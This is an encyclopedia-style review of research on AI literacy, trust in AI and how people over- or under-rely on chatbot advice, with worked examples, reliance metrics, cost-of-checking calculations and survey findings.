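# AI literacy, trust in AI systems and unequal reliance

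## What AI literacy, trust and reliance mean and how they are measured

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to understand, use and critically judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers in education and computing began to define it in earnest around 2020, and schools, employers and governments have since come to treat it as something people should have. Much of the interest rests on the assumption that people who understand AI will rely on it when it is right and notice when it is wrong. That assumption links literacy, trust and reliance, which are different things and need separate measures.

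Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe for him. The chatbot says it is. AI literacy includes knowing that a chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text, and that such a system can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system whose output one cannot fully check. Reliance is acting on that output, as the man does if he takes the painkiller because the chatbot said it was safe.

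AI literacy, trust and reliance often go together, but they don't have to. A person may know that language models can produce fluent falsehoods and still take a pill on a chatbot's advice because it is eleven at night and the pharmacy is shut. Another may know nothing about language models but ring the pharmacist out of habit. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload as reasons, separate from trust, that people rely on a system. It also cites health as an area where a wrong suggestion from an LLM could lead to unsafe treatment.

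### What counts as AI literacy

Much later work starts from the definition of AI literacy that Long and Magerko proposed in *What is AI Literacy?* (2020). They define it as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with them, and use them as tools online, at home and at work. It requires some ability with computers but not programming, since most people who deal with AI will never need to write code. Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, including university syllabuses, textbooks and opinion polls, to find out what experts think non-specialists should know about AI and what non-specialists tend to get wrong. They grouped 17 competencies under five questions.

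| Question | Competencies |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | Recognising AI; discussing what makes something intelligent; knowing that there are many ways to build "intelligent" machines; telling general from narrow AI |
| What can AI do? | Knowing AI's strengths and weaknesses; imagining future AI |
| How does AI work? | Knowledge representations; how computers make decisions; the steps of machine learning; the human role in AI; data literacy; how computers learn from data; interpreting data critically; how AI acts on the physical world; sensors |
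| How should AI be used? | Ethical issues |
| How do people perceive AI? | Understanding that people program AI systems |

Nine of the 17 competencies concern how AI works. The man with the headache mainly needs one of the others, understanding AI's strengths and weaknesses, which means knowing what kinds of problem AI handles well and using that knowledge to decide when to turn to it. Long and Magerko connect this competency with trust, because people's trust in AI varies a good deal from task to task. It also goes out of date fastest. In 2020 they wrote that humans were still better at most tasks that call for creativity or for carrying knowledge from one field to another. Someone who still believed that in 2026 would misjudge the chatbots of the time. So a person can explain machine learning correctly and still have a poor idea of where a current system fails.

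Ng, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizing AI literacy*, reviewed 30 peer-reviewed articles and proposed a shorter, four-part scheme adapted from older kinds of literacy: know and understand AI, use and apply it, evaluate and create with it, and deal with the ethical issues. Checking the chatbot's answer against the leaflet in the painkiller box would belong to the "evaluate" part. Several teams have built questionnaires on this scheme, and others have extended it. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, use six parts, adding the ability to detect whether an application uses AI and a separate competence with generative AI, which produces text or images. Even this scheme may now be too narrow. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed the available instruments and found none that tests the full range of skills needed to supervise an AI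 agent, such as limiting its permissions or checking that it did the work it reports as finished.

### Tests and self-ratings

Researchers measure AI literacy either by asking questions with right and wrong answers (tested AI literacy) or by asking people to rate themselves (self-reported AI literacy).

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote both test questions and self-rating items for teachers in Taiwan, all based on the four-part scheme. One test question concerns "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more or less varied. Teachers choose which of four classroom tasks about a video game best suits a high temperature. The right choice is brainstorming new costumes for the characters, where variety helps. The wrong choices are a guide to the game's maps, an ordered list of the characters' abilities and a step-by-step plan for winning. In the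 self-rating item for the same part of the scheme, teachers rate from one to five how far they agree that they are skilled in using AI applications for daily tasks, and a teacher who has never heard of temperature can honestly choose five.

Teachers also rate themselves on whether they are always cautious about the misuse of AI technology. This item is closer to a measure of attitude than of knowledge, so if a survey found that people who score high on such items trust AI less, the wording could explain part of the link.

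Self-ratings long dominated the field because they are short and easy to give to thousands of people. Verí reports that Lintner's systematic review, completed in mid-2024, found 16 AI-literacy scales, 13 of them self-reports. Tests have multiplied since. Markus and colleagues built the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) by collecting 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, cutting them to 107, and trying those out on 514 German-speaking adults. The final version has 51 questions. A later 12-question short form has norms from 2,131 adults, with a median of eight correct answers. The Generative AI Literacy Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions about generative systems.

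Two findings in Verí's review are evidence in the tests' favor. AICOS scores correlated at .58 with scores on another knowledge test, so the two tests seem to measure something in common. GLAT scores predicted students' performance on tasks with generative AI better than the students' own ratings of their ChatGPT skill did. Test scores and self-ratings are only weakly related, so a finding about one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

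Zhang and colleagues point out that some GLAT questions require knowledge of tokenization (how a model cuts text into pieces) and retrieval-augmented generation (letting a model look up documents before it answers). A teacher who gets these wrong may only be unfamiliar with the vocabulary. A more basic limit of knowledge tests, according to Verí, is that high scorers can still depend on AI when they shouldn't, while low scorers may be careful to check whatever it tells them. Finding out whether knowledge changes how people use AI therefore requires measuring their behavior separately.

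### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. A standard one, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 items. McGrath and colleagues, whose study Verí reviews, checked that it works for present-day AI and made a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. The short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, though people don't always act on their intentions.

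*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argues that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people use it well. A user may trust a system highly because its answers match what they already think, without assessing any of them. Another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. Some papers also call accepting advice "demonstrated trust", though "reliance" is a clearer term.

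Trust can also be too high or too low for the system in question. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. If a chatbot gives right answers to 80 in 100 questions about medicines, a user who expects about 80 to be right has calibrated trust on that subject. The same expectation would be too low for a subject on which the chatbot is right 99 times in 100. But a user who knows that 20 answers in 100 are wrong does not thereby know which 20. For that one has to look at what people do with each answer, and researchers count two kinds of mistake:

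- **Over-reliance** is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. As a rate, it is the number of wrong answers the user accepts divided by the number of wrong answers.
- **Under-reliance** is rejecting the advice when it is right: the number of right answers the user rejects divided by the number of right answers.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Its rate is the share of all answers for which the user does either.

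### Three users and 100 answers

An invented example shows why researchers have to count both mistakes, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. A chatbot gives 100 answers about medicines, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three people decide which to act on. User A accepts them all. User B has heard that chatbots make things up and rejects half at random, so on average accepts 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. User C accepts 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

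| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 40 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Appropriate reliance rate | 80% | 50% | 88% |
| d′ | no finite value | 0 | about 1.9 |

B's over-reliance rate is half of A's, so a researcher who reported only that rate would count B as a success and miss the 40 right answers B rejected to get there. If acceptance indicates trust, B trusts the chatbot less than A does but is no better at judging its answers. Lower trust alone doesn't mean better calibration, and B's trust is too low for this system, since B accepts only half the answers from a chatbot that is right four times in five. C accepts 84 answers, far more than B, but acts on fewer wrong ones.

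The last row of the table puts the quality of a user's judgement into one number. The index d′ (read "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice a person accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice the person accepts, and

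d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 40% becomes −0.25. B accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so B's d′ is 0 − 0 = 0. C accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so C's d′ is 1.64 + 0.25, or about 1.9.

User A's d′ can't be calculated directly, because z has no finite value at 100%. Researchers get round this with a small correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to a count and 1 to its total whenever a rate came out at 0 or 1. Applied to A, the correction gives rates of 80.5/81 and 20.5/21 and a d′ of about 0.5. A made no distinction between right and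 wrong answers, so this d′ comes entirely from there being more right answers than wrong ones. d′ should therefore be interpreted with care in any study where many participants accept everything.

A companion measure, the response bias c, captures the user's general readiness to accept answers. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, and a negative c means a lean towards accepting. B's c is 0 and C's is about −0.7. We can picture each answer as giving the user an impression of how sound it is, with the user accepting any answer that passes a certain threshold. AI literacy might raise that threshold, as a warning does when it makes people suspicious of everything, and this would increase c. It might instead give users knowledge that makes bad answers look worse than good ones, which would increase d′, or it might have neither effect.

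How much the two mistakes matter depends on what the user does after rejecting an answer. Suppose B finds a replacement for each of the 50 rejected answers. B gets more right answers than A only if over 80% of the replacements are right, and someone who can find answers that good has little need for the chatbot. C rejects only 16 answers, most of them wrong, and does better than A if more than a quarter of the replacements are right. Berger and colleagues make the same point in general form, that leaning towards accepting the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. This calculation treats all errors as equal, but acting on one wrong answer about medicines may do more harm than ignoring a dozen good ones.

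### Why published rates differ

The rates in the table divide by all the wrong answers or all the right ones, but not every study does so. About half of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed compare the final decision with the advice, much as above. Another ten count only the cases in which the person's own first answer differed from the AI's, because accepting a wrong answer that someone would have given alone does not show that the advice influenced them. These studies report relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and relative self-reliance, the share in which a person who started out right kept their answer when the AI's was wrong.

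The choice can change a result a good deal. C accepted 8 of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers, so C's over-reliance was 40%. Suppose that C, working alone, would have made the same mistake on 5 of those 8 and answered the other 15 questions correctly. If only those 15 questions count, C accepted a wrong answer on 3 of them, and over-reliance is 20% for the same behaviour.

Counting this way requires the person to answer before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments included that step. The method suits a doctor who reads a scan before seeing the software's result, but it works less well for the man with the headache, who asked the chatbot because he had no answer of his own.

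When people disagree with an AI, their decisions can look very unlike User A's. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person, people took its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Putting these two averages into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a lean towards rejecting advice. Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance in these data, although Raees and Papangelis find that research has paid more attention to over-reliance. Few of the tasks resembled a conversation with a chatbot, and the figures exclude cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

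All these rates also require each answer to be either right or wrong and each user to either accept or reject it. Answers from an LLM are often partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, and some concern matters of opinion. For example, the chatbot may correctly say that the painkiller is safe with one kind of blood-pressure tablet but not mention another. A user who accepts only part of such an answer fits none of the table's rows.

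### The digital divide

If some people handle AI answers as C does and others as A does, it matters who they are. Researchers who study inequality and technology describe a digital divide with three levels. The first is access, meaning whether a person has the device, connection and money to use a technology. The second is skill and kind of use, meaning what people can do with the technology and what they actually do with it. The third is benefit, meaning whether use leaves people better informed, healthier or better paid. AI literacy belongs to the second level, and *From Digital Literacy to AI Literacy* (Memarian and Doleck, 2026), a review of 72 studies, accordingly treats it as an extension of the digital literacy that educators were already teaching. Reliance is one way that differences in skill and use lead to differences in benefit. If A and C are given the same free chatbot, the gap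 in access between them closes, but A will still act on all 20 of the same wrong answers and C on 8.

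## Why knowing more about AI could lower, raise or not change reliance

A course on how AI works might turn User A into someone like User C, who rejects most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones. It might also make A wary of every answer, make A more enthusiastic about the chatbot, or change nothing. Researchers have offered at least five accounts of how knowledge of AI affects reliance, and they lead to different predictions about which answers a person will accept after learning more.

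| Account | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | Fewer | Fewer |
| Technology acceptance | More | More |
| Calibration | Fewer | About as many |
| Overconfidence | More after a little learning, fewer after a lot | More after a little learning, then about as many |
| Effort | About as many | About as many |

Strictly speaking, demystification and technology acceptance are explanations of AI receptivity, a person's readiness to use AI at all. Their rows in the table are based on the assumption that people who are more willing to use AI also accept more of its answers, which isn't necessarily true.

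### Demystification and technology acceptance

Some tasks seem to need a human quality. Predicting whether a joke is funny, for example, seems to need a sense of humor. Someone who can't imagine how software could do this may credit it with a sense of humor and find its performance magical. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) argue in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that the resulting awe makes AI attractive. A person who knows that the software is matching patterns can explain its performance without crediting it with a sense of humor, and so feels less awe. The people in their studies who knew more about AI also rated it as more capable, so a low opinion of its abilities doesn't explain this effect.

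The magic account covers only tasks that seem to need a human quality. If the gap in eagerness to use AI between people who know little about it and people who know more were the same for arithmetic as for jokes, magic could not explain it. Tully and colleagues found that for tasks that don't call for human qualities, people who knew more about AI were more eager to use it. Whether a painkiller is safe looks like a question of fact, so the account gives little reason to expect the man with the headache to lose interest in the chatbot if he learned how it works.

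Technology acceptance research assumes that people adopt tools they find useful and easy to use, and knowing more about AI should make it seem both. Business people seem to expect this too. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target for AI products, all 36 chose those who know more about AI. Hu (2026), in *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students*, adds trust to this explanation, reasoning that people who understand a system feel less uncertain about relying on it. Among 450 students in China who already used ChatGPT, higher self-rated AI literacy was associated with higher trust (a standardized coefficient of 0.50), but the link was much weaker among students who felt anxious about AI.

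Hu's students answered everything in one survey, so feeling literate may have led them to use ChatGPT heavily, or heavy use may have made them feel literate. The literacy scale also asked whether they could assess how trustworthy ChatGPT's information is, and feeling able to do that is an obvious reason to report trusting it. A stronger test would teach people about a tool and follow them over time. The account would be wrong if they came to find the tool easier and more useful but trusted and used it no more than before. Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI are less receptive to it, which seems to contradict the account, but they used knowledge tests while Hu used self-ratings, and the two are only weakly related.

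### Calibration and overconfidence

Most AI literacy courses rest on the calibration account, in which people who know how a system fails can reject its wrong answers and keep the right ones. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) concludes that more information helps only when it lets users do something specific, such as tell reliable systems from unreliable ones.

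Suppose that 12 of the chatbot's 100 answers about medicines cite a published study, and that 8 of those 12 are wrong because the study does not exist. One user has learned only that chatbots make mistakes and rejects 12 answers at random. On average, that removes two or three wrong answers and nine or ten right ones, so over-reliance is 88% and d′ is 0. Another user has learned that chatbots invent references and rejects the 12 answers that cite a study. That removes 8 wrong answers and 4 right ones, so over-reliance is 60% and d′ is about 1.4. Both users accept 88 answers, so a study that measured only acceptance would find no difference between them. The second user's rule stops helping once the developer fixes the fault, and then leads the user to reject good answers.

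The calibration account therefore predicts that people who know more about AI will have a higher d′, meaning that they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The account fails if they reject both equally often, even if their trust has fallen a lot.

Learning a little about AI could lead people to rely on it too much by making them overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the recommendation came from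 AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, rose to 25% at intermediate levels, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

This matches the predicted curve, but the switching rate doesn't isolate over-reliance because it combines cases where the recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong. The people at the top of the scale may have been discerning or merely stubborn. The "background" index also measured mostly exposure. Quiz questions about AI made up a fifth of it, and the rest covered familiarity and experience, such as having read about AI in the news or written code.

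*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), a study led from Aalto University, measured overconfidence in 246 people who used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They got 13 right on average but believed they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, although the correlation was only 0.21. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence." That is too strong a claim to base on a weak correlation with a self-rating, because people who tend to overrate themselves will overrate both their understanding and their score. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no relation to how many problems people solved.

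The effect of overconfidence on reliance also depends on what people are overconfident about. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 participants, 73% of the least accurate group overrated their own performance on the task, compared with 11% of the most accurate group, and the least accurate group relied on the AI less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar when people checked facts with AI help: participants gave about the right weight to the AI's assessment but too much to their own information. So people who overrate their knowledge of medicines may ignore good advice, while those who overrate their ability to judge a chatbot may accept bad advice. The account in the table concerns the second kind of overconfidence, and it would be wrong if people with a little knowledge of AI accepted no more wrong answers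 than people with none.

### Effort and the cost of checking

People can know that chatbots make mistakes and still not check their output. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described accepting unread output as "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others said they checked when the stakes were high but didn't when they were rushed or when the system had been doing well.

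In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefits. They had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes picked the wrong exit. Over-reliance fell when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. It also fell when the display made errors easier to see, and it was zero among 15 people who saw the AI's path change color wherever it ran through a wall. Neither change taught participants about AI. If over-reliance had stayed the same when the stakes rose or checking got easier, that would have been evidence against the effort explanation.

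In its simplest form, checking an answer pays when

p × L > k,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and k is the cost of checking. Dividing k by L gives the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than it saves. The table below assumes that a check takes five minutes and always finds the error, and it counts losses in minutes too. Checking pays wherever the expected loss is more than five minutes.

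| Loss from a wrong answer | Break-even error rate | Expected loss if 20% are wrong | If 2% are wrong | If 0.2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (a spoiled dinner) | 25% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 600 minutes (a wrong figure in a report) | 0.83% | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 30,000 minutes (a dangerous mix of medicines) | 0.017% | 6,000 | 600 | 60 |

The recipe is not worth checking, even if the chatbot is wrong one time in five. The figure in the report is worth checking unless the error rate is below about 1 in 120. The medicines are worth checking in every column, and would be as long as the chatbot erred at least once in 6,000 answers. The 30,000-minute loss is arbitrary, and many people would put it far higher, which would strengthen the case for checking.

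As systems improve, skipping the check becomes sensible for more questions, but people may carry the habit over to questions where it isn't. At an error rate of 0.2%, a user sees on average 499 right answers for every wrong one, and that experience gives them no sign that a question about medicines still needs checking. An error may also harm someone other than the person who decides whether to check. If a wrong figure causes its author 20 minutes of embarrassment and a client 600 minutes of work, the author has no selfish reason to check it.

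It also becomes more expensive for employers to reward staff for checking as AI errors become rarer. Suppose a company pays a reviewer a bonus for each error caught, and each check takes five minutes. To cover the reviewer's time, the bonus has to be worth 25 minutes' pay when one answer in five is wrong, and 2,500 minutes' pay when one in 500 is. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes their work in *When better AI makes oversight harder*. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which recruiters who received better AI predictions put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those who received worse ones. Agarwal and colleagues also saw effort fall when the AI was confident, but the effect on the quality of people's judgement was small.

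Learning about AI changes whether a person checks an answer only if it moves p, their estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, across the break-even rate. Suppose a user believes that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and learns that the true figure is 20%. The user still has no reason to check the recipe and already had reason to check the report, so neither decision changes. If an error would lose the user 50 minutes, however, the break-even rate is 10%, and the user would now have reason to check.

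Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a fuller version in which people choose how long to check. An error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to put right if it slips through. Finding it saves 590 minutes, so checking breaks even at an error rate of 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the true error rate is 9%, someone who believes it is 0.9% loses about 33 minutes per task, while someone who believes it is 90% loses only 7. If the true rate is 2%, someone who underestimates it tenfold loses about 2.5 minutes, while someone who overestimates it tenfold still loses 7. Knowing the error rate accurately therefore has some value in deciding how thoroughly to check, and too much suspicion wastes less time than too little only when the system errs fairly often. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, so it remains unclear how closely people follow it.

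People may not judge accurately when AI output is worth checking. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), between 21% and 54% of participants chose to use AI on simple tasks for which almost nobody had predicted using it, and the researchers found no saving in time or effort. People who misjudge the effort of doing a task themselves may well misjudge the effort of checking one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Five minutes of checking will also feel longer to people with a low need for cognition, who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of respondents said they always verified a language model's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never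 did.

The half who check selectively may be behaving most sensibly, but a standard over-reliance rate counts every wrong answer they accept against them. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) makes the general point that nobody can judge whether people over-rely on a system without first deciding how much checking would have been best.

### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject

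The table assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share s of errors, checking is worthwhile when s × p × L > k, and s depends heavily on what the person knows about the subject. If the man with the headache knows how language models work, he knows that some of the chatbot's answers about medicines will be wrong, but a pharmacist who has never heard of a language model may see at once that this answer is wrong. If recognizing the error takes the pharmacist ten seconds, the break-even error rate is 30 times lower than for someone who needs five minutes with a leaflet, so even trivial answers become worth checking.

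Studies that measure only AI literacy can confuse it with knowledge of the subject being tested, because people who know more about AI may also know more about that subject. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying language-model answers in food science, lists AI literacy, expertise in the subject and familiarity with the task as separate factors in over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn measured skill at the task by counting how many of five practice aircraft each person identified correctly. Each extra correct answer lowered the chance of switching to follow the AI by about one percentage point. Participants knew their practice scores, though, so this could reflect confidence as much as skill.

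Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee that people will spot an AI's errors either. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. In the recruiting experiment, the loss of accuracy came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who presumably knew the most about judging applications. People also often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject, as the man with the headache did, so they often lack the knowledge most useful for spotting an error.

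## Surveys comparing people's AI literacy with their trust and use

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether people who understand AI trust it more, depending largely on how researchers measure literacy. People who score lower on AI literacy tests are usually keener on AI, but people who rate their own literacy higher report more trust and more use.

Most of the evidence from tests comes from seven studies by Tully and colleagues, who argue that AI appeals to people who don't understand it because it seems magical to them. In four polls the researchers ran, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

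### Countries with more AI expertise

The first of the seven studies compared 27 countries. It measured AI literacy with a "talent" score from the Global AI Index, a ranking by the news company Tortoise Media. The score combines the number of people with AI job titles, online programming activity and course-taking. The study measured AI receptivity with an Ipsos poll of 19,504 adults in late 2021, using the average share of people in each country who agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier.

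Receptivity was lower in countries with more talent. The coefficient on the logarithm of the talent score was −8.80, so agreement was about six percentage points lower, on average, for each doubling of the score. Rich countries have more programmers, and their publics may be warier of AI for other reasons, so Tully and colleagues adjusted for the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. That cut the coefficient to −5.27, or under four points per doubling. Entering the three components separately gave −5.85, and adding economic and population growth barely changed it. Development seems to account for at most about 40% of the original link.

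Twenty-seven countries is a small sample for a model with up to six predictors. A bigger problem is that the talent score counts specialists, while Ipsos polled the general public. A country can have thousands of AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI, so this comparison can't show that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

### Five samples of individuals

The other six studies measured knowledge and receptivity in the same people, using two tests of knowledge. For the first, the researchers drafted 47 questions and kept 25 after consulting data scientists and programmers. Some are about AI, such as what training data is for and what a deepfake is. Others are about American health-privacy law or where not to store passwords, so the test partly measures general digital knowledge. The chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote the second test, which has 17 questions,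 one for each competency on Long and Magerko's list. In one, people choose which of four things does not run on AI (a basic calculator). In another, "general AI" is the correct name for a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, and "strong AI" is scored as wrong, although many people use the two terms interchangeably.

The table covers five of the six studies. Its last column gives each result as a correlation, calculated from the published t statistics and degrees of freedom with the formula r = t/√(t² + df).

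| Participants | Questions in test | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra right answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | 25 | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | 17 | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults, a representative sample | 25 | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
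| 1,000 online participants | 17 | Agreement with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

All five correlations are negative, but they vary a lot in size. In the representative US sample, people who got ten more answers right rated their preference for AI about one point lower, on average, on a seven-point scale, for tasks such as thinking up a funny story or recommending what to do on a date. When people judged general statements about AI products, which are closer to the questions in opinion polls, the correlation was close to zero.

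Among the 401 online workers, those who knew more about AI also tended to know more about history, biology, geography and literature (a correlation of 0.51). After adjustment for general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt technology, the coefficient for AI literacy was slightly larger in magnitude, at −0.11, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to general knowledge.

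### Less capable, more frightening and still more attractive

Neither perceived capability nor fear explains why people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. Among the 1,000 online participants, those with lower scores rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effects on humanity, yet they were slightly more receptive to it. Adjusting for perceived capability and fear made the link between low literacy and receptivity stronger. In a follow-up survey of 202 people, those who knew less about AI also considered it less ethical to give tasks to AI. Another follow-up, with 203 people, found no difference between people with lower and higher literacy in how capable they thought AI was.

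To test whether seeing AI as magical explains the link between literacy and receptivity, Tully and colleagues asked participants whether AI seemed like wizardry or seemed to conjure answers out of thin air. People with lower literacy scores agreed more. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of that link runs through those answers. In the representative US sample, the path through magic accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 of the total of 0.10, or roughly 10% to 30%. Among the 1,000 online participants, a path from magic through feelings of awe to receptivity was about as large as the whole link, though that link was small.

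These estimates assume that people like AI because they find it magical, but in a one-off survey, they might instead call it magical because they already like it. An experiment in the paper's appendix came closer to testing the direction. In it, 1,032 US adults were given a description of AI songwriting as either enchanting or efficient and asked whether they would use it to write a song for a friend's birthday. If a sense of magic explains the link between lower literacy and greater willingness to use AI, the enchanting description should strengthen that link. The correlation between literacy and willingness was −0.12 with the enchanting description and −0.06 with the efficient one, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

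### When knowing more went with wanting AI more

In the last study, both positive and negative associations appeared in one sample. Tully and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 members of a consumer panel to rate one of two sets of ten tasks. The sets covered the same fields, but only one contained tasks that seem to need human qualities.

| Field | Seems to need human qualities | Does not |
|---|---|---|
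| Cooking | Creating a fusion recipe that represents a cultural heritage | Scaling a recipe for 4–6 people up to 75–100 |
| News | Writing an opinionated editorial | Checking facts and sources |
| Health care | End-of-life care and counseling | Analyzing medical test results and writing a report |
| Change in preference for AI per extra right answer, all ten tasks | −0.12 | +0.08 |

People who knew more about AI wanted it less for the first set of tasks and more for the second. People of average literacy preferred AI about 1.2 points more for the second set than for the first. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 1.7 points for people one standard deviation above average literacy and 0.6 points for people one standard deviation below it. People who knew more about AI therefore distinguished more sharply between kinds of task. The study can't show whether those distinctions were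 right, because it didn't measure how well AI does any of the tasks.

Careless answering could produce some of these results. People who click at random do badly on any test and average near the middle of any rating scale. The 401 online workers' average use was only about 1.8 on the five-point scale, whereas random clicking would average 3, so careless participants would look like heavy users who know little about AI. They would also fail to distinguish between the two sets of tasks. Most of the studies used attention checks, and the link remained after adjustment for general knowledge, on which careless people would also do badly. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to fully explain the links, but it may have made them look larger.

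Even if the results are sound, they measure receptivity, which is different from trust or over-reliance. The scale for undergraduates comes closest to measuring reliance, because its top option was to submit the chatbot's text as written and the option below it was to check the facts first. But the students said what they would do with text they hadn't seen, so their answers don't show whether they would have accepted errors. One of the four Ipsos statements is about trust, but it concerns whether people trust companies that use AI as much as they trust other companies. It would also be odd to say that people who think AI is less capable and more dangerous trust it too much.

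### Surveys based on self-ratings

The largest survey based on self-ratings found the opposite pattern. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Participants rated how much they knew about AI and how well they could use it, for example whether they could evaluate the accuracy of its responses. To measure trust, the researchers asked how willing participants were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it.

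People who trusted AI more used it more often (correlation 0.48). Among employees, trust in AI at work correlated with AI training and with self-rated knowledge and ability to use AI (0.23 to 0.45). In the researchers' model of what predicts trust, confidence in institutions and current safeguards had the strongest influence, followed by the benefits people expected from AI, both ahead of knowledge.

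Respondents' ratings of their own ability call for some caution, because 60% said they could use AI effectively, but 61% had no AI training and 48% reported limited knowledge of AI. Both answers can be honest, since many AI tools are easy to operate, but people who can operate a chatbot may not know when it is wrong.

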